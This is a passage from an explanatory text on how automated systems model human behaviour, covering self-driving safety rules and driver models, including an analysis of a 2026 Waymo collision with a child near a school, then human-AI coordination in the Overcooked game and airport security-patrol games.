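A company that might otherwise be liable has an interest in how such rules define responsibility. However, Mobileye's researchers proposed that regulators, rather than companies, should set the numbers.

### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to assume

In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published a standard called IEEE 2846. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) asks, for example, whether software should assume that a person could jump sideways into the road at any moment, or assume only what experience suggests is foreseeable.

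The assumptions can be limits on how other road users move. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to driving data. They defined scenarios, identified which features of that movement mattered for safety, and put numbers on the limits.

A companion guide from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose the values, check how the safety model behaves with them, and update them as a situation develops. Updating makes the limits more like a forecast. For instance, after a driver runs a red light, the limits can be changed to allow for further violations by that driver. IEEE warns that following the guide does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

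### UN Regulation 157 and its model drivers

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car within its lane while they are switched on. The 2021 text, as Lexploria reproduces it, sets a minimum following distance by multiplying the car's speed by a time gap from a table. At 60 km/h the gap is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. The RSS formula, with the settings used above, gives 32.6 metres at that speed if the front car may brake at 8 m/s² and 26.8 metres if it may brake at 6 m/s². The table does not specify how hard the driver ahead might brake, but its distance at this speed is close to the RSS distance for the milder braking.

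Where the regulation sets no specific requirement, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". An annex contains two computer models of such a driver, which engineers can use to judge whether a person could have prevented a particular crash. If the model driver could have prevented it, the automated system should too. Otherwise, the crash counts as unpreventable, and the system can only make it less severe.

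These models describe how a driver responds to danger, whereas the RSS limits describe how much danger other people may reasonably create. A mistake in either has similar consequences. If the model driver reacts too slowly, crashes that a real person would have avoided count as unpreventable. In simulations of 38 real near-crashes that human drivers had escaped, one of the models crashed in three.

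### The UN's wider rules in late 2026

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules were not yet in force in early December. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the working party behind them expected them to take effect in January 2027.

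The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements. Under the older one, countries that apply the rules accept each other's approvals, so a vehicle produced in one can go on sale in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada voted for the rules under the newer agreement, which has no such provision. Their votes do not make the rules national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin a process of adopting some or all of the text, and must notify the forum if it decides it can't.

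UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) describes rules that rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough). A table in the draft lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. In May an expert proposed counting animals as road users. Others questioned whether a car should then have to respond to insects, and the experts put off the decision.

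The general standard is again a competent and careful human driver. Under draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, it would be up to manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard. They could use a model driver, a list of good driving behaviours, or both, and no approach would be presumed better.

The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, shows that the meaning of the phrase is unsettled. Members of the public often found it somewhat ambiguous, and an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete test for lane-keeping systems, which would have to drive as well as someone who qualifies to train as a driving examiner. One respondent to the British call for evidence argued that a higher standard could make human drivers more aggressive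 if automated vehicles seemed too cautious. This is only one person's opinion, but it describes the same problem as the cut-ins.

### Whether "reasonable" is a forecast under another name

The main objection to all these rules is that they still depend on judgements about human behaviour. Setting b_front at 8 m/s² implies either that drivers rarely brake harder or that nobody should have to prepare for it when they do. The first is a forecast that treats rare events as impossible, and the second is a moral judgement about who should bear the risk. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, calls its distinction between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social" because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

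A fixed limit is also a cruder forecast than one that assigns probabilities. The car prepares fully for braking at 7.9 m/s² and not at all for braking at 8.1, even though the two are almost equally likely. It is therefore overcautious below the limit and overconfident above it. It also treats an attentive driver the same as one who has been braking erratically for the last kilometre.

Supporters can accept most of this and reply that the judgement is at least open to inspection. IEEE argues that formal safety models are transparent because engineers can verify them mathematically. Anyone who disagrees with 8 m/s² can put another number into the formula and see how the gap changes. After a crash, investigators can check whether the front driver braked harder than the limit. Neither is possible with a neural network whose assumptions about braking are spread over millions of weights.

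This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but it is strongest for the following distance, which has only four settings. The full version of RSS adds limits for sideways movement, pedestrians and hidden vehicles, and some of these vary with the road or the weather. Someone also has to disclose the numbers before others can inspect them. Inspectors can then show that a car kept to its limits, but they need records of how people drive to find out how often people exceed those limits.

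## Models of attentive but limited drivers

One test of an automated system under UN Regulation 157 is whether a competent and careful driver could have prevented the same crash. Even a sober driver who is watching the road sometimes brakes too late, so a realistic driver model has to make mistakes too. Chan and colleagues produced mistakes by giving each simulated person a particular bias. Other researchers start from bounded rationality and restrict what a simulated driver can see, how quickly she takes in evidence and how many manoeuvres she can compare. They then check whether she makes mistakes in the same situations as real people.

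### When a driver starts to brake

Traffic engineers have traditionally treated reaction time as a property of the driver. One influential set of figures allows about 0.7 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected one and 1.5 seconds for a surprise intrusion. Engström, Liu and colleagues argue in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022) that fixed times don't work on real roads. In experiments where the car ahead braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and differences in the set-up, chiefly the time gap between the cars, explained 88% of the variation between studies. It is also often unclear when to start timing the response. If two cars are approaching a red light, the driver behind expects the car ahead to brake and may already be slowing down when its brake lights come on.

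In this account, a driver starts with an expectation about what others will do. Observations that contradict it surprise her and gradually change her mind. In an emergency, she brakes or swerves once her new belief is strong enough.

Suppose a driver on a main road sees a car coming up a side road. She is 99% sure that it will give way, and she will brake once she is 90% sure that it won't (the numbers are invented). In each tenth of a second, the car is three times as likely not to slow down if it isn't going to give way. If it doesn't slow down, she needs 0.7 seconds of this evidence before she brakes. If she had started out only 80% sure that it would give way, she would have needed 0.4 seconds. Stronger evidence would also make her brake sooner. If the ratio were nine instead of three, she would brake after 0.4 seconds even if she started out 99% sure.

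Her delay comes partly from her own assumption that other drivers will follow the rules. That assumption is usually correct, and it saves her from braking at every junction. She could respond sooner by acting on weaker evidence, but she would then brake for more cars that were about to stop anyway.

Engström and colleagues fitted a simple version to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a US project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 people. They kept only cases in which the driver was watching the road and was not drowsy or under the influence of drink or drugs. Two people watched each video and marked when the first surprising evidence appeared and when it was clear that the gap was closing. The time between these two points is the ramp-up time, and the best-fitting line, in seconds, was

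$$\text{response time} = 0.63 + 0.47 \times \text{ramp-up time}$$

If the danger becomes clear in half a second, the predicted response time is 0.87 seconds. If the danger takes 3 seconds to become clear, the predicted response time is about 2 seconds. A fixed response time of 1.25 seconds is too slow for the first case and too fast for the second.

The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for only about 30% of the variation in response times. The method also depends on people judging what a driver would have found surprising. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes a way to calculate surprise from predictions of what road users will do. Engineers could use this calculation when testing software or in a moving car.

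The wider evidence is also mixed. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that model traffic decisions as a gradual build-up of evidence. In several comparisons, these models described response timing better than fixed delays did, but the models didn't consistently outperform other kinds of model. Most of the publications didn't test their models on new data.

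### A driver who never looks away

Waymo uses this account of response timing in a benchmark called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). Waymo (2022) acknowledges that no such driver exists, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. The company compared its cars with this model in simulated emergencies before it removed the human from the driver's seat in Chandler, downtown Phoenix and San Francisco. It has tested new software releases the same way since.

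NIEON covers only the response to a conflict that has already begun. The modelled driver starts from whatever the automated car was doing at that point, including its speed. The benchmark can therefore assess the emergency response separately, but it can't show whether a person would have avoided the emergency by driving differently beforehand.

### Choosing a way out

The response-timing model predicts when a driver will act, but not whether she will brake or swerve. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated driver that can brake or swerve. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer.

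The simulated driver sees how large another vehicle appears and how fast it is growing in view, but she can't detect very slow growth. From this she estimates where the vehicle is and imagines many paths it might take. At first she mostly imagines paths that follow the norms of the road, such as staying in lane. If the other vehicle breaks a norm, she gives more weight to the possibility that it will break others.

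She then considers how her current plan would turn out on those paths. The worse it looks, the faster surprise builds up, and when the total reaches a threshold she searches for a new plan. Until then she only extends the old one. The search tries a limited number of plans and concentrates on variations of the best ones found so far. She picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

$$\text{expected free energy} = -(\text{pragmatic value} + \text{epistemic value})$$

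Pragmatic value measures how well the likely outcomes match the driver's preferences. She wants to keep her speed, stay in lane, avoid harsh steering and braking, keep a safe distance, and avoid collisions or at least make them less severe. Epistemic value measures how much she would learn. She needs 0.2 seconds to move her foot between the pedals.

This is still close to a rational-choice model, since the driver chooses the best plan she can find for her own goals. Her mistakes come from what she can't see, what she expects and how little time she has to search.

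Uncertainty alone can stop a driver from avoiding a crash. Suppose an oncoming car is drifting into her lane. If it keeps crossing, swerving left is safe and scores 0, but if it turns back, swerving left causes a crash that scores −100 (these values are invented). Swerving right has the opposite results. Braking in her lane scores −40 on average. If the car is equally likely to keep crossing or turn back, either swerve scores −50 on average, so she brakes. Once she is 80% sure that the car will keep crossing, swerving left averages −20 and becomes the best option, but by then there may be no room to swerve.

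### Three emergencies

In the first scenario, the car ahead suddenly braked. Across 896 runs with different speeds and gaps, the simulated driver responded later when the gap was longer and braked harder when the situation was more urgent, as people did in earlier studies.

In the second, an oncoming car steers into the driver's lane. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, had put people in this situation in a driving simulator, with 21 or 22 responses for each of three angles. When the car cut across steeply, most people escaped towards the opposite lane. When it came only partly into their lane, they typically steered towards the edge of the road. At the medium angle it headed straight for them, and most crashed. The simulated driver showed the same pattern and crashed in 82.3% of the medium-angle runs.

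Schumann and colleagues had adjusted the model's settings by hand to match the human data in these two scenarios, so the third is a better test. They kept the same settings and simulated a car turning right on a red light into the path of a driver with a green light. They compared the results with the first responses of 52 people in a Canadian simulator study. Half of these people faced a car that had been waiting at the line, and half faced a car that arrived without stopping. Both the people and the simulated driver avoided most collisions with the waiting car but often hit the one that didn't stop. Their median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of each other. About a tenth of the people facing the car that didn't stop crashed without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because they were distracted, which the simulated driver never is.

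### Seven reduced versions

To find out which limits mattered, Schumann and colleagues removed one part of the model at a time:

| Part removed | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Build-up of surprise before replanning | Responded much too fast; mostly crashed when the oncoming car came only partly into the lane |
| Uncertainty about the other car's movements | Avoided every crash with the oncoming and turning cars |
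| Delay in changing pedals | Braked about 0.2 seconds sooner |
| Judging movement from apparent size | Braked too soon for a distant car ahead |
| Inability to see very slow growth | Braked too soon for a distant car ahead |
| Expectation that others follow norms | Avoided nearly every crash with the turning car |
| Epistemic value | Little difference in these scenarios |

Several of these changes made the simulated driver safer in the tests, but some of that safety was luck. Without uncertainty, it swerved early, which worked because the oncoming car kept crossing. If that car had turned back into its own lane, the swerve could have caused a crash. Without the expectation that others follow norms, the simulated driver was unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic, because any car in the next lane might have been about to swerve into it. Human drivers who trust others to obey the rules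 face the same tradeoff between overconfidence and overcaution as automated ones.

The researchers also let the full model consider ten times as many plans. Collisions fell from 82.3% to 51.6% at the medium angle, and from 6.3% to 3.1% when the car came only partly into the lane. This suggests that limited reasoning causes some human crashes, though neither drop directly measures how many plans a frightened person considers. The first drop is good evidence about the model, but the second is weak because, with 64 runs in each condition, it amounts to about two crashes instead of four. With the larger search, the simulated driver still crashed in about half the medium-angle runs, so uncertainty and misplaced trust in the other driver probably matter as well.

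Schumann and colleagues also tried ADAPT, a leading learned predictor, on the oncoming-car scenario and found that it matched people poorly, probably in part because its training data contained few emergencies. In their own model, the other driver never reacts to what the simulated driver does. Nobody has tested the model on drivers outside Britain and North America, who may have different habits and expectations.

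### Taking back control

A driver who has just taken over from automation may not be fully attentive yet, and her limits can change from one second to the next. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates those limits while she drives, so that the car can intervene before she makes a dangerous mistake.

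The model has three kinds of limit. The first is error in judging distance. The typical error σ grows with the distance r up to a maximum:

$$\sigma(r) = \min\left(\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + (k r)^2},\; \sigma_{\max}\right)$$

Here σ₀ is the error at close range, and k sets how fast the error grows with distance. If σ₀ is 1 metre and the error reaches its maximum of 10 metres at 150 metres, the driver typically misjudges a car 50 metres away by about 3.5 metres.

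The second limit is an aversion to objects that grow rapidly in view, like that of Wang and colleagues' simulated pedestrian. The model subtracts c × tanh(1/τ) from the driver's reward, where τ is the estimated time in seconds until she reaches the object and c is the strength of her aversion. The penalty for an object 1 second away is about three times the penalty for one 4 seconds away. The third limit is a delay between deciding and acting. At 30 m/s, the car travels 9 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds.

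A program learned by trial and error how to drive well under these limits. When a real person takes over, the software compares many possible combinations of limits and gives more weight to those that best predict her steering and pedal use. It tries to identify the cause of a surprise, whereas the drone built by Fisac and colleagues lowers its confidence after any surprise, regardless of cause.

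In tests with 41 participants, the adaptive model detected more of the hazardous takeovers than models with fixed limits, and did so earlier. Its estimates also rose and fell with measurements of the participants' eye movements, which suggests that it was tracking something about attention but doesn't prove that each estimate was right. A driver may brake late because she misjudged the distance, because the approaching object didn't alarm her or because her foot was slow. The forecast for the next second could be the same in all three cases, but the right help differs. An earlier warning is useful if she misjudged the distance, but if her foot was slow, the car may need to brake for her.

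### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. She fell when the Waymo car hit her, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries.

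In *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, Waymo said that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo didn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON.

This is a large difference, since a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph, but a slightly faster response is enough to produce it. Assuming both brake at 8 m/s², the Waymo car braked for about 3.2 metres before the impact and the modelled driver would have braked for about 1.2. A car at 17 mph covers the extra 2 metres in about a quarter of a second, and software could plausibly respond that much sooner than a person. However, The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure was difficult to verify because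 Waymo had not released a video of the crash. The NTSB has since cited video from the car and from a school camera.

### Whether the car was going too fast

If Waymo used the model in its usual way, the modelled human driver was also going 17 mph when the girl appeared. In that case, the result shows how well the car reacted, but not whether a careful person would have been driving that fast.

Driving 2 mph slower could have prevented the collision. Steady braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduced it by 17² − 6² = 253, and stopping from 15 mph takes a reduction of only 15² = 225. If the car had braked equally hard from the same point at 15 mph, it would have stopped just short of her. The speed limit where she was hit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

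The same calculation for the modelled human gives 17² − 14² = 93, so that driver could have stopped from nearly 10 mph. The true figure is somewhat higher, because a slower car covers less ground before the driver reacts. So an attentive person who had slowed to 10 mph beside the queue in case children ran out would probably not have hit her. But many people drive faster than that, and a driver doing 25 mph would probably have hit her before starting to brake.

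The investigation that NHTSA opened on 28 January concerns this earlier stage. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time, whether it keeps to speed limits in such places, and what it did after the impact. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB had published a conclusion by early December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a separate query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November.

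The car couldn't see the girl, so it could not have predicted that she would run out, but it could have predicted that children often appear from behind vehicles outside a school at 8:30 in the morning, and slowed down. RSS also requires caution where something blocks the car's view, but only against hidden people who move within limits defined as reasonable. Whether it would have required a lower speed here depends on whether those limits cover a child running into the road near a school. Driving at 10 mph instead of 17 adds about 5 seconds to every 50 metres. Nobody was in the Waymo car, so slowing down would have delayed only any traffic behind it.

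In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a benchmark called ReD (Reference Driver), which uses the active-inference model. The company says that ReD can also simulate how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts, which would bring the comparison closer to NHTSA's question. Someone would still have to decide how much a competent driver slows down near a school. Crashes like the one in Santa Monica are also difficult for the active-inference model as Schumann and colleagues described it in 2025. They wrote that it needed further work to represent how drivers notice sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street, and how they allow for several people hidden behind obstacles.

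## Partners in a cooking game and opponents in security patrols

Two drivers about to collide both want to avoid it, so a mistake by either one hurts both. In a contest, one side's mistake usually helps the other. The cost of wrongly assuming that a person is rational therefore depends on whether that person is a partner or an opponent. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with two small games in which a machine goes left or right and a person then does the same. The values 3, 7, 8 and 1 in this table are theirs, and the other four are invented:

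| Machine | Person | Contest: machine's points | Shared task: points for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 1 |
| Left | Right | 9 | 8 |
| Right | Left | 3 | 5 |
| Right | Right | 7 | 4 |

In the contest, the person wants the machine to score as little as possible. A rational person always goes left, so a machine that assumes a rational opponent goes right, which gives it 3 points. If the person goes right by mistake, the machine gets 7 points instead of the 9 it would have got by going left. But by going right, it always gets at least 3.

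In the shared task, the machine goes left because it expects its partner to go right, which would earn them 8 points each. If the partner goes left instead, they get 1 point each, the worst result in the game. Going right would have guaranteed at least 4. If the partner makes mistakes more than half the time whichever way the machine goes, going right is also better on average.

The two plans solve different problems. Let x be the machine's plan, y the person's behaviour and U the machine's points:

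$$\text{contest: } \max_x \min_y U(x,y) \qquad\qquad \text{shared task: } \max_x \max_y U(x,y)$$

The contest plan already allows for the person doing whatever is worst for the machine, so the machine does at least as well if they do anything else. This holds for every zero-sum game, where each side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If the best plan involves choosing at random, the guarantee applies to the average result. The shared plan relies on the person making the best possible choices, so any other behaviour leaves the machine with no better a result, and possibly a far worse one.

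### Cooking with a copy of oneself

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) practises against copies of itself. This has produced agents that beat experts at Go. Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to work much less well for cooperation, and tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. There were five kitchens:

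| Layout | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players easily bump into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The players have to get past each other on a circular route |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them around it |

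The researchers recorded pairs of people playing, kept 12 to 17 games per layout, and split the games into two sets. They used behaviour cloning on the first set to build a model of human play, then trained an agent by trial and error to score well with that model as its partner. In the tests, a second model, cloned from the other set, stood in for a new person. The agents used for comparison were trained without human data, one by self-play and another within a population of three agents.

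The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners like themselves but far worse with the stand-in. They struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better.

Sixty people recruited online then played all five layouts, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both rivals in three layouts and about the same as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation. In some layouts, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people. Carroll and colleagues suspect it did worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit because the clone was a poor model of people there.

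These results exclude 41 of about 300 games. In some, the person did nothing or the recording was too short, but in many the person was deliberately uncooperative, for example by getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With the excluded games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Excluding them makes sense for measuring teamwork between willing partners, but a robot in a public place will also meet uncooperative people, as the one in the Caltech cafeteria did.

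### What the agents got wrong

In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually relied on everyone moving in a particular direction for each part of the task. People didn't favour one direction, so the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots. It waited for its partner to empty that pot while the partner filled the other one.

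Both failures can happen even when the human is rational. A self-play agent assumes that its partner plays well and also that, among equally good ways of playing, its partner will pick the same one. Going clockwise works as well as going anticlockwise if both players do the same, so two perfectly rational strangers could collide by choosing different directions. Some of the lost points therefore come from assuming a shared convention, and the experiment doesn't separate these from the points lost by assuming skill.

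People made up for some of the agents' faults. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept trying to take one route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in the way, so people learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues think this adaptation explains why the gap between agents was smaller with real people than with the stand-in, which couldn't learn. The score doesn't measure how much the human partners had to adapt.

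A model of people can also do harm if the agent relies on it too heavily. The researchers tested a planner that treated its forecast of the partner's next moves as certain and searched for the best actions given that forecast. It worked well when it had the stand-in's own model. When it used the first clone instead, which also came from people playing the same kitchen, it often got stuck in a loop with the stand-in for the rest of the game, and the team earned little or nothing.

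### A forecast that learns habits

Laidlaw and Dragan wanted a forecast that needs no recordings of other people but can still pick up a person's habits, which the usual noisily rational model misses because it treats errors as independent. Their Boltzmann policy distribution applies the noisily rational formula to whole policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. The model assumes that a person settles on one policy and keeps to it:

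$$P(\text{policy}) \propto P_0(\text{policy}) \, \exp(\beta \, J(\text{policy}))$$

J is the policy's average total reward, with later rewards counting for less, and β is the rationality coefficient. P₀ is a starting weight, which Laidlaw and Dragan set to favour people who act much the same way whenever they are in the same situation.

Suppose there are three routes, and everyone has a usual one that they take on 90% of days, choosing each of the others on 5%. Route B is the best, so the software starts by assuming that it is the usual route for 90% of people, with 5% each for A and C (these numbers are invented). The chance it gives to route A changes as it watches someone take that route:

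| Days on route A so far | Chance of route A tomorrow |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 4 | 90% |

A model with independent errors would stay at 9% throughout. The new model can also assign an inferior action a probability above 50%, which the noisily rational model can't do when the values are fixed.

Overcooked has too many possible policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a list of 1,000 random numbers into a policy, and rewarded it for policies that were successful and varied. They drew 50,000 policies from it, simulated a game with each, and trained a second network to predict the next action from everything the player had done so far.

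They tested the forecasts in three of the five layouts, using the human games recorded by Carroll and colleagues. The noisily rational model and a self-play agent predicted people's actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which needed recordings of other people in the same kitchen. The new model used only the goal of the game and up to three minutes of the current player's behaviour.

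The comparison with chance is weaker evidence against the noisily rational model than it seems, because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the player did nothing for a moment, and a model can score well just by predicting that. This is why even a version that had no information about the goal looked good at first. Without the "stay" actions, the noisily rational model improved, but the new model and the clone were still more accurate. The clone was then slightly more accurate than the new model.

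Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents to cooperate with each model of people. Agents trained with the new model scored consistently higher than those trained with the noisily rational one, and came close to those trained with a clone. All were tested with a cloned stand-in for a human partner. Giving the agents a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference, even though the model was meant to adapt to habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train.

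### Practising with many kinds of partner

Another approach is to prepare an agent for many kinds of partner instead of predicting a particular one. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, describe self-play agents as overfitted to their training partners. A natural remedy is to vary the partners, for example by having an agent practise with copies of other agents saved early in their training, when they still played badly, as well as with fully trained ones.

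Laidlaw and Dragan point out that it is hard to choose how much the partners should vary. If they vary too little, none of them resembles a real person, and if they vary too much, no single way of playing suits them all. An agent trained like this also produces no explicit forecast of what a person will do that engineers could check.

Recent results are encouraging. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played one-minute games with several types of agent. The agent trained with varied, imperfect partners scored significantly higher than the others and collided with people less often per soup delivered. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners. Its agents outscored earlier agents across the five original layouts when paired with cloned stand-ins for people, and the researchers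 also tested them with people in two of those layouts.

Carroll and colleagues considered whether their human model helped only because it exposed the agent to more situations, but thought this unlikely. They wanted to see what would happen if a single agent had to learn to cook in any kitchen. The newer results make exposure to more situations a more plausible explanation, though an accurate model of people may still add something.

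A high score doesn't always mean good teamwork. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved over successive games as they worked out a shared strategy. Teams of a person and an AI agent didn't improve, because the agent could do most of the cooking alone. The people gradually took over more of the deliveries, with no visible effect on the score. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) therefore uses kitchens in which teams of two or three can't score well by working separately. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) had people play for four minutes at a time, several times longer than in most earlier studies, partly to see whether agents adapt to a partner during a game.

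### Airport patrols and the rational attacker

Security agencies, by contrast, have to predict people who want them to fail. At Los Angeles International Airport, a program called ARMOR helps schedule patrols at random, so that an attacker who watches the airport can't learn where the guards will be. According to *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013), ARMOR and most similar systems assumed a perfectly rational attacker. Such an attacker learns how often each target has a guard and then picks the target with the highest expected value.

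This might seem safe, because an opponent's mistakes can't hurt in a zero-sum game. But attackers and defenders don't always value targets in the same way. Suppose one patrol protects two terminals and the attacker must choose one (all numbers invented). The defender loses nothing if the patrol is there:

| | Attacker, no patrol | Attacker, patrol | Defender, no patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal 1 | +9 | −1 | −2 |
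| Terminal 2 | +1 | −9 | −10 |

If the patrol spends 90% of its time at terminal 1, both terminals are worth 0 to the attacker, and a tiny cut in that share makes terminal 1 the better choice. A rational attacker then goes there and costs the defender only 0.2 points on average. An attacker who picks terminal 2 by mistake costs 9 points. The next table compares this plan with two others, one designed for a noisily rational attacker with β = 0.76 and one that minimises the worst possible loss:

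| Plan | Time at terminal 1 | Loss if attacker picks 1 | Loss if attacker picks 2 | Average loss to a noisily rational attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational attacker | 90% | 0.2 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Noisily rational attacker | 65% | 0.7 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| Worst case | 17% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The first plan does badly against a noisily rational attacker because it makes the terminals almost equally attractive, so about half of such attackers choose the one whose loss would hurt the defender most. Planning for a noisily rational attacker scores 0.5 points lower than the first plan if the attacker turns out to be rational, but 3.8 points higher if the attacker is noisily rational. The title of *Beyond Best Response* (2026) calls a related approach "insurance" against a wrong model of the attacker.

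The schedules also assume that the attacker has watched the patrols, which the defender usually can't know. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that this often doesn't matter, though its result still assumes a rational attacker. If any patrol that can protect a group of targets could also protect just some of them, as in ARMOR, the best schedule against an attacker who has watched is also an equilibrium strategy against one who hasn't.

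### Guards and treasure

Yang and colleagues tested such plans with an online game modelled on the airport's eight terminals. Players chose one of eight gates to open, knowing that guards stood behind three of them. The screen showed the chance of a guard at each gate, the reward if there was none and the penalty if there was one. Rewards and penalties were in points worth one cent each. The researchers tried ten plans for placing the guards with each of seven sets of rewards and penalties, and at least 80 people played each of the 70 combinations.

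With β = 0.55, estimated from earlier players, the plan for noisily rational attackers gave the defender a significantly better average result than the rational-attacker plan in six of the seven sets. In all seven, it beat both the worst-case plan and a plan based on prospect theory with the standard published parameters. The second result is a reason to be cautious about taking those parameters from the literature. But the prospect-theory plan also assumed that attackers always choose the gate that feels best to them, so it may have lost more because it left out random error than because of the theory's account of bias.

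With β at 0.55 or 0.76, the noisily rational model's top choice of gate was wrong for 67% of players in new games, the same as the rational model's. But the noisily rational model spread the remaining probability more accurately. The distance between its predicted shares and the actual shares for all the gates was 0.22 or 0.23, against 0.76 for the rational model. The defender benefited because the resulting plan left fewer valuable gates exposed to attackers who did something unexpected.

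Two other kinds of plan allowed for small errors by the attacker but treated large errors as if they could not happen, so they gave little protection to gates that only a large error would lead to. In one set, a gate offered the attacker a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, so these plans guarded it at most 5% of the time. About 10% of players opened it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time they succeeded.

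### Exploiting a weakness without relying on it

A defender who knows an opponent's habits can do better than by choosing the option with the highest guaranteed score. In the contest at the start, suppose the machine predicts that the person will make a mistake half the time. Going left then earns 5.5 points on average and going right earns 5, so the machine goes left. If the person stops making mistakes, the machine gets 2 points instead of the 3 it could have guaranteed. An opponent who keeps losing has a reason to change, and one might even make mistakes on purpose to get the machine to take the riskier option.

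Mixing the two plans limits this risk. If the machine goes left one time in five, it averages at least 2.8 points whatever the person does, and it averages 7.4 points instead of 7 against someone who always makes the mistake. Its designers can choose how much of the guaranteed score to give up.

A patrol-planning method called MATCH limits the damage differently. It first works out which target t* would be best for the attacker. It then requires, for every other target t,

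$$U^d_{t^*} - U^d_t \le m \, (U^a_{t^*} - U^a_t)$$

where Uᵈ and Uᵃ are the defender's and attacker's expected values, and m is a number the designers choose. With m = 1, an attacker's mistake can't cost the defender more than it costs the attacker. In the two-terminal example, this puts the patrol at terminal 1 for 62.5% of the time, close to the 65% of the noisily rational plan, without any data on how attackers behave.

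Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, report that MATCH had beaten the noisily rational plan in earlier tests, even when the researchers had plenty of data with which to estimate β. They asked whether it was worth modelling attackers at all, and answered with a better model. It keeps the noisily rational formula but replaces expected value with a simple weighted sum:

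$$\hat{U}_t = -9.85 \, x_t + 0.37 \, R_t + 0.15 \, P_t$$

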